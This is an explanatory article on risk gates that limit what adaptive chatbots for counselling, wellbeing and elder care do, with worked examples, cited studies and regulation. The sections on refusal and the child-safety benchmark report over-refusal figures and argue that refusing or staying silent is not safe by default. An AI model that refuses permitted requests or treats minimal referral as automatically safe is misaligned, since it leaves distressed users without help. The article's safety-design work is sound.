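# Risk gates in adaptive dialogue systems: restricting interventions by estimated harm

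## What a risk gate does in an adaptive dialogue system

An adaptive dialogue system is a program that converses with a person and adapts its behaviour to them. At each turn, it chooses whether to listen, ask, advise, warn or hand the conversation over to a human. Researchers have designed such systems for counselling, campus surveys, website sales and emergency evacuation. Some of the actions these systems can take could hurt someone. A risk gate is a rule that compares the estimated harm with a threshold, then allows a proposed action, withholds it, or starts a protective action that the system would not otherwise have taken.

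Many turns only keep the conversation going, but in an intervention the system tries to change what the user does, feels or knows. Continuing without intervening is called the null action. It often does no harm, but it also carries a risk, because a person in danger can leave the conversation without help.

### The dialogue loop

At each turn, the system estimates the user's state from the conversation so far, lists candidate actions, scores them and carries one out. It then uses the user's reply to update the estimate for the next turn.

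*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple adaptive dialogue system for a simulated wildfire, in which an operator has to persuade reluctant residents to evacuate. The program turns the resident's recent utterances into a numerical summary, and a value function trained on past dialogues estimates how well each of several persuasion styles would work from that point on. The program picks the style with the highest value, and a language model writes the next utterance in that style. In training, an agreement to evacuate counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, so the selection rule contains no separate estimate of harm to the resident. The scores are also less dependable than they look. With simulated residents, DiPS succeeded in 63% of dialogues, compared with 81% for a language model given no example dialogues. With human role-players, DiPS succeeded in 79% and the language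 model in 74%.

Estimating the user's state is harder than the tidy loop suggests, since nobody can observe it directly. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, treat it as hidden. They describe a user's relationship with a companion chatbot by five stages, from purely instrumental use (stage 0) to the displacement of human relationships (stage 4). The system has only the cues in the user's messages to go on, so it keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each stage, and revises it after every turn by Bayes' rule:

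$$b_{t+1}(z') \propto O(o_{t+1} \mid z') \sum_z P(z' \mid z, a_t)\, b_t(z)$$

The sum updates the old belief $b_t$ for the likely effect of the last move $a_t$. The factor $O$ then raises the probability of the stages in which the new message's cues $o_{t+1}$ would be common. The formula includes $a_t$ because the system's replies help determine the user's next state, whereas a classifier that labels a finished text does not affect what it measures.

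The list of candidate actions is usually short. *DeepSAGE* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling program that conducts the first session of cognitive behavioural therapy with seven therapist intentions, including Support, Clarify and Normalize Experience, and leaves the wording to a language model. Seven intentions are few enough for a program to score them all at every turn. A gate there could hold back a badly timed challenge to the client's beliefs, but it could not produce a referral because none of the seven is a crisis action.

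Some systems also learn from replies during the conversation. AURA, the survey chatbot that Tang (2026) developed for a university in *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-Being*, scores each answer for length, self-disclosure, emotion and specificity. It maps the scores to a state of engagement and picks the type of the next question, such as validating or probing. It usually picks the type with the highest expected gain, but occasionally picks one at random in order to learn. It then uses the observed change in answer quality to correct the expectation, and after 10 to 15 exchanges it resets for the next person. A random question does little harm in a campus survey but might do great harm in a conversation about suicide, which is one reason to put a gate between choosing a question and asking it.

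### A wellbeing chatbot with four moves

For example, a wellbeing chatbot can listen, ask directly about the user's safety, suggest a coping exercise, or offer crisis contacts. Listening is the null action, and the other three are interventions. A user has just written that she has hardly slept for a week and no longer sees the point of anything. For each action, a model estimates how useful it would be and assigns a risk score, which represents how likely or how severe a harm is. For now, harm means that she leaves the conversation in greater distress or danger than she entered it. The figures are illustrative.

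| Candidate action | Usefulness | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Listen (null action) | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Ask directly about safety | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Suggest a coping exercise | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Offer crisis contacts | 0.40 | 0.06 |

A system that simply takes the most useful move suggests the exercise.

### Blocking gates and triggering gates

A blocking gate allows a candidate action only if its risk score is at or below a threshold. The candidates that pass form the admissible set, and the system chooses among them by usefulness:

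$$a_t = \arg\max_{a} U(s_t, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad r(s_t, a) \le \tau$$

Here $s_t$ is the estimated state, $U$ the usefulness, $r$ the risk score and $\tau$ the threshold. With $\tau = 0.10$, the admissible set contains two moves, the direct question and the crisis contacts. The question is more useful, so the chatbot asks it. Listening, the null action, also fails the test, with a risk score of 0.12. If a designer exempted it because saying little seems harmless, the gate would admit a move with three times the estimated risk of the direct question. If no candidate passes, the system needs a fallback action chosen in advance.

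A triggering gate starts a protective action when the estimated risk of the situation, or the need for help, is above a threshold. It does not need a proposed intervention to evaluate. Suppose the chatbot uses the estimated risk of continuing to listen, 0.12, as the risk of the situation, and the trigger threshold is again 0.10. The gate fires and the chatbot offers crisis contacts, regardless of the values in the usefulness column. Designers should choose the protective action in advance. *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* (2026), a design for software that coordinates care tasks, states that an emergency does not permit the model to act arbitrarily.

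Blocking and triggering gates can both raise false alarms, acting when no harm would have followed, and both can miss, doing nothing when harm follows. A blocking gate's false alarm withholds a helpful exercise, while a triggering gate's false alarm shows a crisis number to someone who wanted to complain about a bad week. If the risk model breaks down and no score arrives, a strictly built blocking gate lets nothing through, while a triggering gate never fires. These differences are a reason to run both in systems for vulnerable users.

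A blocking gate can act before or after the system chooses a response. The website sales agent specified in *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* (2026), a design without a tested implementation, first computes its allowed actions from the state of the conversation, the business's evidence and its policy. The language model selects only from that set, and requests outside the configured scope go to a human. *PsychēChat* (2026), a counselling framework, checks afterwards. One language model drafts the counsellor's reply, another simulates three possible client reactions, such as withdrawal or explosive anger, and a safety agent reviews them before it approves the draft. A gate that checks afterwards can judge the actual words, but when it refuses a reply, the system has to find another while the user waits.

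### Penalties and content filters

Designers often handle risk by subtracting it from a reply's score. In *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents*, Manir and Oates (2026) score each possible reply by its support for the user's autonomy, minus the risk of dependency, minus 1.25 times the risk of coercion, plus 0.35 times its supportiveness. An extra point of coercion risk can therefore be offset by 1.25 extra points of autonomy support. In the chatbot example, usefulness minus risk is 0.46 for the direct question and 0.45 for the exercise, so the system chooses the question. If the usefulness of the exercise rises from 0.60 to 0.70, its score rises to 0.55 and the system chooses it instead, although its risk is still 0.15. A gate that blocks replies with a risk above 0.10 stops the exercise in both cases.

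A penalty in a training reward is even less like a gate, because it shapes what the system learns but checks nothing when the system acts. It can also be very small relative to the rest of the reward. In DeepSAGE, Zhang and colleagues reward their counselling program for relevance and for the client's self-disclosure, and subtract 0.001 for each turn spent in the current stage. After ten turns in one stage, the penalty is 0.01, while relevance alone can add up to 1. This penalty concerns only session length, but a penalty for harm would be similarly weak if the designer set its weight too low.

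Unlike a penalty, a gate can block one move and allow another because of a tiny difference in estimated risk. At a threshold of 0.10, it blocks the most helpful move on the list if that move scores 0.101 and allows a nearly useless one that scores 0.099, even though few risk models are accurate to the third decimal. Designers can combine gates and penalties. The dementia-care planner in *Governed AI-Agent Coordination for Dementia Care* first removes every action that fails its checks on consent, roles, approval, data quality or risk, then applies weighted penalties to the rest. Manir and Oates also define a gated rule, which chooses the reply with the highest utility among those whose estimated risk stays under a limit that depends on the user's vulnerability. But their step-by-step procedure generates five replies and takes the one with the highest utility, without checking the limit. Their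 gain, a mean utility of 0.41 against 0.16 for a fine-tuned baseline on 200 test examples, is therefore evidence about ranking with penalties, and weak evidence at that, since the models that pick the replies also grade them.

A content filter checks the text of a reply but, unlike a risk gate, does not choose among actions. *Can Virtual Agents Care?* (2026), for instance, adds a separate safety-filtering language model to a wellbeing agent. Such filters catch abusive text or instructions for self-harm, but the breathing exercise in the example would pass any of them because its text is harmless. The danger lies in offering it to this user at this moment instead of asking whether she is safe. Picano and Niyato similarly criticize filters, reminders and usage limits for applying the same criteria to everyone and being unable to detect that a series of acceptable replies is moving a particular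 user towards dependence.

### Risk and uncertainty

Risk is the probability of harm. For their companion chatbot, Picano and Niyato define it as the probability of reaching a harmful condition given the user's profile, the current stage of the relationship and the system's response. Uncertainty is how imprecise the estimate of that probability is, given the available evidence. For example, the coping exercise might score 0.08 for two users. The first has talked with the chatbot for forty turns, and the plausible values range from 0.06 to 0.10. The second has sent one ambiguous message, and the plausible values range from 0.01 to 0.35. A gate that allows risks up to 0.10 lets the exercise through for both users if it checks only the score. If it checks the upper end of the range instead, it still allows the exercise for the first user but blocks it for the second.

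The gate acts on uncertainty because a clearly high risk and an unclear one call for different moves. If a user has described a plan to kill herself, the risk is high and well established, and further exploratory questions add little. If she has written only that she is tired of everything, the useful next step may be to find out what she means. The action selector in *Know You Before You Speak* (2026), a system for motivational counselling, is a language model instructed to weigh the need to learn more about the patient against what would best advance the patient towards change. In the wellbeing chatbot, asking directly about safety narrows the range of estimated risk most. However, Tang warns that aggressive probing can bring longer answers while reducing trust.

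Designers build uncertainty into the decision in several ways. In the self-harm screening system described in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), each of three agents can label a case safe, unsafe or escalate. An agent escalates when it can't confidently choose safe or unsafe from the evidence, and the case moves to a more specialised agent. Picano and Niyato keep a set of candidate models of how the user might react, and allow a reply only if at least one sequence of later replies satisfies the safety limit under every model in the set. The dementia-care planner adds uncertainty to likelihood, potential harm and deviation from routine in a single index. This sum is convenient for routing cases, but a high value may reflect either a dangerous situation or a broken sensor, which need different responses.

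Gating on the upper end of the risk range is too cautious at the start of a conversation. The range is wide for nearly everybody on the first turn, so a blocking gate would stop most interventions and a triggering gate would fire for most newcomers. A risk model for a wellbeing chatbot would also need to record where its evidence comes from, so that it can tell a stated intention from an inferred one. The sales agent in *Commercial Intent in Human-AI Conversations* keeps such a record. It stores with each item in its state the turn that supports it and whether the visitor stated it outright, so that a guess is not later treated as a fact.

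### Origins

The earliest precursor of the risk gate comes from pattern recognition. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) let a classifier decline to answer when the probability of the likeliest class fell below a threshold set by the relative costs of errors and rejections. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with this cost-based form of the idea. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. Dialogue adds another difficulty, because a system that declines to act still affects the user, whereas a character rejected by a text-recognition system can wait for a clerk to read it.

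Spoken dialogue systems took up the same device for misheard speech. Developers commonly had the system reject an utterance when the recogniser's confidence fell below a preset value, often one set by intuition. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems*, objected that a fixed value strikes an arbitrary balance between misunderstandings and false rejections. Using data from a system that booked conference rooms, they estimated how much harm each type of error did and set a separate threshold for each state of the dialogue. Skantze (2007), in *Making grounding decisions*, extended the system's options from two to four: accept what the user said, repeat it back in passing, ask for confirmation, or reject it.

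Skantze separated uncertainty from the consequences of being wrong, which he measured in syllables of extra talk. His system guided pedestrians through a virtual city. By his formulas, wrongly accepting that the user can see a mailbox adds about 76 syllables, wrongly accepting that a building has two storeys adds about 11, and accepting the wrong destination adds about 262. The system should therefore treat these cases differently even when it is equally confident in each. Asking for confirmation is worthwhile over a wide band of confidence for the mailbox, never for the two storeys, and nearly always for the destination. Skantze derived these results from 2,007 utterances by 16 participants and had not yet tried the new thresholds in a running system.

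The idea of restricting the actions themselves came from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) placed a shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces a choice only if that choice is unsafe. The shield does not change the reward and interferes as little as possible. It must rule out every state from which harm has become unavoidable, just as a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before the edge. This requires a formal statement of what counts as unsafe and a model of how the surroundings respond. The model may be coarse but must err on the side of caution. In the grid worlds of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software generates that model automatically from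 the environment, but no one can generate a model of a user that way. Picano and Niyato apply shielding to conversation by assuming a family of user models, and their results on choosing replies come from simulation.

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues proposed bounding risk in dialogue in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* (2017). They worried about chatbots that steer a depressed user towards painful topics and car assistants that call for a sharp left turn at high speed. They thought absolute guarantees of safety were probably out of reach, because these would require a complete definition of safety in dialogue. They considered a conditional guarantee feasible, in which developers train a model to predict unsafe behaviour and then put an upper bound on the probability that the system produces a response the model classifies as unsafe. The bound covers only what the predictor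 recognises as unsafe, so a wellbeing chatbot whose predictor misses indirect talk of suicide can stay within its bound and still fail a user who writes that way.

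## Choosing the actions, the harms and the fallback

Before designers can set a threshold, they have to decide which harms the risk score counts, whom those harms affect, how long after a reply a harm can appear and still count, and which actions the system can take. The gate can't respond to harms or choose actions that the designers leave out.

### Which harms, to whom, and over what time

The same reply can be harmless for one user and dangerous for another. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 50 types of risk that chatbots pose to older adults, drawn from 25 incident reports, 1,000 posts from an online forum on elder care and six earlier studies. The list includes a risk only if frailty, cognitive decline or another age-linked factor makes the same exchange materially more dangerous than it would be for a typical younger adult. For example, instructions for repairing a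 ceiling light alone in the dark may lead an older person to fall. A question about the highest tower nearby may indicate a risk of suicide if the user adds that he is old and life feels meaningless. Sixty online participants rated groups of these risks for severity on a 7-point scale, and self-harm and suicide scored highest, at 6.64. Fan and colleagues concede that a single severity score cannot capture both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A gate that relied only on these ratings would treat a remote danger of suicide like an imminent one.

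The available actions can also shape the list of harms. *CR4T* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites chatbot replies for teenagers. The system covers sexual content, abuse, self-harm, illegal behaviour and drugs, but leaves out privacy and disinformation, partly because rewriting a single reply does little about them. That is reasonable for a rewriting tool, but a designer who chooses the harms for a whole gate this way scores only those the system can already handle. It is safer to list the harms first and then check that each one has an action.

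Some harms fall on people outside the conversation. *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, a framework whose fixed list of critical risks includes help with violence and the exposure of private individuals' data. A score for the user's distress would not measure either risk.

The period over which harm counts matters just as much. DeepSAGE, the counselling program with seven therapist intentions, measures relief as the client's distress at the start minus the lowest distress at any point in the session, so a client who calms down halfway through but leaves in despair gets a good score. Schleider and Morris (2026), in *Debate*, worry about a longer period, arguing that general-purpose chatbots are optimised for replies that feel helpful in the moment, which need not improve how a young person copes later. For the wellbeing chatbot in the earlier example, harm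 meant that the user left the conversation in greater distress or danger. That definition is fairly easy to apply to a transcript, but it misses what she does later that night. A window of a week would catch more, but the operator would need a way to learn what happened and would find it harder to attribute to one reply.

### Doing nothing and refusing are not safe by default

Schleider and Morris argue that silence and refusal are not safe fallbacks for young people in distress, although designers often treat them as safe when a system is in doubt. Refusals and bare crisis-line referrals may reduce the developer's liability, they write, but some users have felt dismissed by refusals, and many adolescents cannot arrange therapy on their own. They cite a 2023 randomised study by Cohen, Dobias and themselves that compared a standard crisis-line response with a longer one built as a single-session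 intervention. Users who received the longer response showed a larger drop in hopelessness and were more than twice as likely to use the resources provided. The study supports choosing a fuller protective response over a minimal one, though it did not test refusal. Morris, who runs Koko, also has a stake in the question because Koko has paid partnerships with OpenAI and Character.AI.

To measure how often language models refuse, An and colleagues sent 513 prompts, nearly all from two child-safety benchmarks, to four models. Of the 2,052 replies, 262 failed by their criteria, 237 because the model refused and 25 because the reply was unsafe. But the criteria treat every refusal as a failure, even when the prompt asks for something that no one should give a child, so the count doesn't measure how often a refusal hurts anyone.

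Refusal therefore needs its own risk score in the list of candidates, just like the null action.

### A counselling policy with no crisis action

DeepSAGE shows that a policy can respond poorly when the right action is missing from its options. Zhang and colleagues inserted high-risk messages into suitable stages of the therapy session and recorded which of the seven intentions the trained policy chose. The messages concerned self-harm, abuse, psychosis-like beliefs, acute panic, medication and dependence on the chatbot. In every scenario the policy chose Identify Maladaptive Cognitions, which looks for unhelpful thoughts behind the client's distress. One client reported that her partner had shoved her the night before and that she was scared to go home. Looking for distorted thinking is a poor response because her fear may be accurate.

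Zhang and colleagues explain the choice as the closest action available, since it invites clients to put distressing thoughts into words. But the policy used all seven intentions in ordinary sessions, while in this test it chose the same one for a suicidal client and for a client asking which medication to take. The test therefore provides no evidence that the policy could distinguish an emergency from an out-of-scope question.

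The gap arose because Zhang and colleagues started from a longer published list of therapist intentions and kept only the seven most commonly used, dropping Set Limits and Give Information among others. Selecting by frequency in ordinary sessions removes the actions that a system needs rarely but urgently. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding escalation to a person, referral to crisis resources, refusal to diagnose or prescribe, and explicit boundaries for dependent users. They also warn against deploying DeepSAGE in its current form, although in their comparison of chatbots they describe it as redirecting high-risk users.

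### A graduated ladder: SLIP and ETHICS

A gate with only two outcomes has to treat a vague worry as an emergency or ignore it. *SLIP & ETHICS* (Kim, 2026) describes three levels of response for a Korean journaling app. The SLIP protocol sets the level, using a set of tags called ETHICS. At "none", the app carries on as usual. At "soft", it adds a gentle check-in, such as asking whether the user is sleeping well, and logs the event for review. At "hard", it shows crisis resources and logs an alert for immediate internal monitoring. The app analyses each diary entry after the user submits it, so Kim's results concern entries, not the turns of a live conversation.

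| Stage | What it examines | Effect on the level |
|---|---|---|
| Score rules | Two scores for the text | Sets none, soft or hard |
| Tag check | Signals such as isolation or self-harm | Can only raise it |
| Context check | The text, if the score rules found a suspect pattern | Can raise it or release it to none |
| History check | Interventions over the last seven days | Can only raise it |

The score rules use two ratings, each from 1 to 5, that a language model gives every entry. Affect intensity is how directly and vividly the writer expresses emotion, and narrative dynamism is the inner drive of the story, whether happy or sad. Six rules run in a fixed order, and the first match sets the level. If both scores are 1.0 or lower, the level is hard, because Kim interprets the combination as numbness and a collapse of activity. If both are 4.5 or higher, the level is only soft, because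 high energy may mean a productive week or the start of a dangerous one. Three more rules assign soft to other low or mismatched scores, and the last assigns none to everything else. Kim chose the thresholds by judgement and adjusted them during the deployment.

In the tag check, a warning tag such as hopelessness raises the level from none to soft, and a self-harm or crisis tag raises it to hard. Crisis tags must first pass a cross-check, which Kim added after a cheerful entry set off a child-abuse alert. The entry contained a Korean compound meaning "according to one's philosophy", which includes the word for "abuse". Among other conditions, the cross-check requires a sentiment score below 30 out of 100. It removed the false alarm, but it could also remove a true one when somebody writes about suicide in a calm or cheerful tone.

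Only the context check can lower the level. A second language model reads the entry and lowers the level to none if it finds absorbed, goal-directed work or an ordinary state. This follows Kim's principle that a system should not treat high energy as an illness. For example, the score rules set an entry about a creative project, with scores of 4.6 and 4.7, to soft, and the context check returned it to none. The history check then sets the level to hard after three consecutive days at soft or above, or five such days out of seven.

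Kim ran the app for about ten weeks, from December 2025 to February 2026, and analysed 68 entries by 10 users. The ladder's output was active for only 36 entries. It was "none" for 32 of these, "soft" for four and "hard" for zero. The context check released all five entries that had reached the high-energy rule. Kim takes the many "none" results as a sign that the system avoids over-triggering, but without independent information on how the users were doing, the results could also mean that it missed cases.

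To test situations missing from the real users' entries, Kim ran 91 AI-generated entries by five fictional personas through the same pipeline. Of the ten entries from the persona in crisis, five reached hard and one reached soft. Keywords caught 40% of the suicidal statements and the tags caught all of them. But when another persona, with a history of trauma, wrote that she wished tomorrow morning wouldn't come, every layer missed it.

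Of the trauma persona's 31 entries, about 25 got soft, one got hard and five got none. If she wrote daily, with only five quiet days in the month, at least five flagged days must have come in a row, and the history check should have raised several of these to hard. Either the test did not run that check as Kim describes it, or the entries were not from consecutive days.

### Eight days without an intervention

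One persona wrote an entry every day for 30 days. From day 9 to day 16 she slept two to four hours without tiring, spent the equivalent of more than $1,500 on impulse, made grandiose plans and stopped taking her medication. The ladder returned "none" on all eight days. On day 14, after two hours of sleep and a $500 purchase, the model tagged her entry "flow-state". The first hard intervention came on day 20, when her mood had crashed and she wrote that she didn't know why she was alive.

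Kim presents this as a conflict between safety and the principle of not pathologising high energy. But the context check, the stage that applies the principle most directly, never ran. The user's affect intensity never exceeded 4.0, so the high-energy rule did not fire, and her cheerful tone kept an anxiety tag from raising the level. Sleep, spending and medication were all in the text, but neither score measured them. The history check could not help either, because it counts earlier interventions and there were none. The soft check-in, which asks about sleep, might have distinguished her from a healthy enthusiast with little downside, but the system would use it only after detecting a possible problem.

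Kim then added three tags (high energy despite little sleep, grandiosity and impulsive spending) and ran the same entries through three models. An intervention at the soft level or above counted as detection.

| Model | High-risk days detected (of 8) | False alarms on healthy entries (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 0 |

GPT-5 caught four days because its higher scores triggered the high-energy rule, and two more through the new tags. So the same ladder can work much better when a stronger model produces its inputs. There is still very little evidence, though. Kim wrote the tags after seeing the episode that the system had missed, and the eight days belong to one invented person. Even if the ten healthy entries were independent, a system with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a one in nine chance of raising no false alarms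 on them. Analyzing an entry took about 3 seconds and cost $0.002 at the low end, and took 75 seconds and cost $0.045 at the high end. A 75-second delay is acceptable for a diary, but a person in conversation usually won't wait that long.

### Between allowing and refusing

A ladder changes how strongly the system intervenes. A gate can also change what the reply contains, before or after a model writes it, while letting the conversation continue.

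CR4T intervenes after the reply is written. A classifier assigns the teenager's message to one of five risk domains, a language model writes a reply, and two detectors check it for unsafe content and refusals. If either detector flags the reply, the system rewrites it under rules for that domain. For self-harm, it removes methods and dosages, acknowledges the distress and encourages the user to seek support. Rewriting turned 177 of the 262 failed replies (68%) into safe replies that did not refuse. The rate depended heavily on the model, with 95 of 99 replies fixed for Qwen-2.5-7B but only 31 of 91 for Llama-3.1-8B.

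An and colleagues also tried rewriting every reply, including acceptable ones. This reduced refusals from about 12% to 9%, whereas rewriting only flagged replies reduced them to 4%. For Llama, rewriting every reply raised refusals from 17% to 25%. These results are a good argument for gating the rewriter itself. All of these figures come from automatic scoring, and no teenagers took part. The domain classifier is also wrong about one time in seven, and the rewriter then follows the wrong rules.

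Before the chatbot replies, GrandGuard's safeguard model checks whether a message poses one of the 50 risks to an older user, explains the danger, and prepends instructions for the chatbot to follow. Fan and colleagues had found that models often reply unsafely to prompts they can identify as risky. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 95% of the risky prompts as unsafe, but only 45% of its replies to them were safe. The added guidance raised the share of safe replies for all ten models tested, six of which are shown here.

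| Model | Safe replies without guidance | Safe replies with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 56.2% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.6% | 91.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.2% | 82.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.6% | 72.0% |

Part of these large gains may come from the definition of "safe". A safe reply had to avoid enabling harm and explicitly mention the age-related concern, which is close to what the model is guided to do. The safeguard model missed 14% of risky prompts, and the chatbot gets no guidance for those. The before-and-after test used only risky prompts, so it did not measure whether guided replies patronise older people who ask ordinary questions.

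PACT has the model assign a risk label to the request and then look up one of three actions for that label: comply, guide the user towards something safer, or reject. The model first applies a fixed global policy, which covers critical risks and never permits compliance. It consults the operator's own policy only if no global risk applies, so a medical service can allow questions about morphine but cannot switch off the ban on weapons. When Si and colleagues removed the labelling step, the model's score for following an operator's policy fell from 0.557 to 0.234. The explicit label makes the decision traceable, but a labelling error leads directly to a wrong action.

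Si and colleagues prefer guiding to rejecting, and their figures show the price. Across their safety benchmarks, switching the global policy from reject to guide raised average helpfulness from 0.169 to 0.259 and lowered the share of safe replies from 98.4% to 95.9%. In other words, unsafe replies rose from 1.6% to 4.1%, more than double. Their combined score still improved, from 0.140 to 0.201, because of how it treats each reply:

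$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i\, s_i$$

Here $h_i$ is helpfulness between 0 and 1, and $s_i$ is 1 for a safe reply and −1 for an unsafe one. Extra helpfulness in many safe replies can therefore outweigh a few more unsafe ones, just as usefulness can outweigh risk when risk is treated as a penalty. An operator who has set a maximum rate of harm needs to check separately that the system stays within it.

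A system for vulnerable users also needs an action that brings a person into the conversation, because rewriting, guidance and labels only shape text.

### Designing the fallback

The fallback action has to be exempt from the gate, or the system could end up with no permitted action. Designers therefore need to judge the fallback's risk in advance, and the fallback should not depend on the component that has just failed. For example, one assistant in a review of 21 studies by Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, bypasses ChatGPT when it detects suicidality or self-harm and sends rule-based replies that point to crisis lines. TeaBot, another chatbot in the review, can abstain with an uncertainty response when its classifier's confidence is low. But Olisaeloka and colleagues found that crisis-referral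 protocols were mostly underdeveloped and human oversight was limited, and recorded failures included missed suicidal ideation.

A single fallback rarely suits every reason for blocking an action. In the wellbeing chatbot, if the risk is unclear, the chatbot should ask the direct question about safety. If the risk is clearly high, it should give crisis contacts and hand the user over to a person. If the user has asked about changing her medication, it can decline, explain why and name someone who can answer. Handing over to a person requires somebody on duty. When nobody is reading the alerts, a handover has the same effect as the null action, except that the user also receives a reassuring message.

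Schleider and Morris propose that the chatbot offer a brief, structured exercise outside the conversation, whose content researchers can set and test beforehand. They cite a trial in which two online single-session programmes reduced adolescents' depressive symptoms three months later, compared with a supportive control. The trial did not test whether a distressed user would follow a chatbot's link to such a programme.

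### What the law requires

In some places the law now limits the operator's choice of fallback. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, forbids operators to run a companion chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. When users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, the protocol must include a notice referring them to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many such referrals they issued. The statute thus requires a triggering gate and prescribes its action, but sets no numerical threshold. The annual count will omit cases the gate missed, so a detector that overlooks indirect language will produce a reassuringly low number.

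The Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a more demanding response in its draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. The draft called for a person to take over the conversation when a user explicitly raises suicide or self-harm, and for the provider to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A provider can do this only if it has staff available and has collected contact details in advance. Schleider and Morris warn that a system that alerts parents without having clearly explained this to young users may lose their trust and discourage them from disclosing distress again.

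## Estimating the risk of each candidate action

Once designers have listed the harms and the actions, a model has to give each candidate action its own risk score at every turn.

### Scoring the situation and scoring the action

Many safety models read the conversation and return one number for how much danger the user is in. A triggering gate can use such a situation score, but a blocking gate can't, because the score is the same for every candidate. Suppose a model gives the sleepless user in the earlier example a situation score of 0.12. Listening, asking about safety, suggesting an exercise and offering crisis contacts then all score 0.12, and a limit of 0.10 blocks all four. To rank them, the gate needs the probability of harm for each action $a$, given the history $h_t$ of the conversation so far:

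$$r(h_t, a) = P(\text{harm within the next } k \text{ turns} \mid h_t, a)$$

The designer has to state the horizon $k$, the period over which harm counts. The probability also depends on what the system does after $a$, so a score learned from one chatbot's conversations may not be accurate for another chatbot.

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the risk of each possible insulin dose for simulated diabetes patients. At the same glucose reading, a small dose may be safe while a large one causes dangerously low blood sugar, so a risk score based only on the reading cannot distinguish between them. The predictor uses the last 24 minutes of readings and doses to score every possible dose. In 98% of steps, its score fell on the same side of the risk limit as a score recalculated from the next actual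 reading. This shows that the predictor anticipates the next reading well, but Liu, Chen and colleagues note that the recalculated score is not an independent clinical label. The method may also be harder to check in dialogue, because a glucose sensor returns a result every three minutes, while a chatbot may never receive information about what happened to its user.

Past conversations can mislead a model that learns action risks from them. Suppose a service offered crisis contacts to 100 users in acute danger, and 20 of them came to harm. It listened to 900 other users without offering contacts, and 18 of them came to harm. A model that only counts outcomes would estimate the risk of harm at 0.20 for offering contacts and 0.02 for listening, although the contacts may have helped. The designer has to compare users with similar histories or, where several actions are acceptable, choose among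 them at random.

### Classifiers and language models as judges

Guard models are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, separate two tasks. In prompt classification, the guard model reads only the user's message, so it scores the situation. In response classification, it also reads the chatbot's reply, so it can compare several draft replies to the same message. In both tasks, the probability comes from the model's raw scores, or logits, for the words "unsafe" ($z_u$) and "safe" ($z_s$):

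$$p(\text{unsafe}) = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u} + e^{z_s}}$$

The model learned from people's judgments of whether texts broke a policy, not from what later happened to users, so the result only looks like a probability of harm.

A designer without training data can ask a general language model to judge each draft. *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) compared four ways to do this, using 400 replies for each of five kinds of harm. Half of the replies for each kind were harmful. For psychological harm, a single DeepSeek judge found 99% of the harmful replies, but only 68% of the replies it flagged were harmful. When a second model reviewed the first one's score and reasoning, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 79.5%. Having two models debate the reply before another judged it led to more false alarms. With Qwen-Plus, only 52% of the replies flagged after a debate were harmful, barely above the 50% that would result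 from flagging every reply.

False alarms would be a much bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful replies are rare. Luo's figures imply that the single DeepSeek judge flagged about 46% of the safe replies. If 2% of a chatbot's drafts were harmful and the judge performed as it did in the test, only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same judge helps little. In the fourth version, Luo did this with 10, 20 or 40 runs of the DeepSeek judge, and its accuracy on psychological harm stayed at 76.5%. Voting reduces random variation between runs but doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. Using different models doesn't always help either. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested judges on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis and found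 that a single judge slightly outperformed a jury of models.

### GAUGE: risk from the generator's own probabilities

Park, Afroogh and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Feel Comfortable?*, estimate risk without a separate judge. While a language model writes a reply, it computes a probability for every possible next word. Their method, GAUGE, takes the log-probabilities of the words in a fixed emotion lexicon, whether or not the model goes on to write them, and averages them over the reply to get a vector $z$. Beforehand, it learns a direction $\lambda$ from labelled dialogues by moving $\lambda$ towards the vectors of harmful replies and away from those of safe ones. The main risk score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

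$$\text{NRS} = \cos(\lambda, z)$$

A high score means the chatbot's emotional vocabulary is shifting as it does in harmful dialogues, even if no single word is offensive. A second score measures how strongly the reply dwells on the risky emotions. Because the chatbot computes the word probabilities anyway, GAUGE added only 2–3% to the running time.

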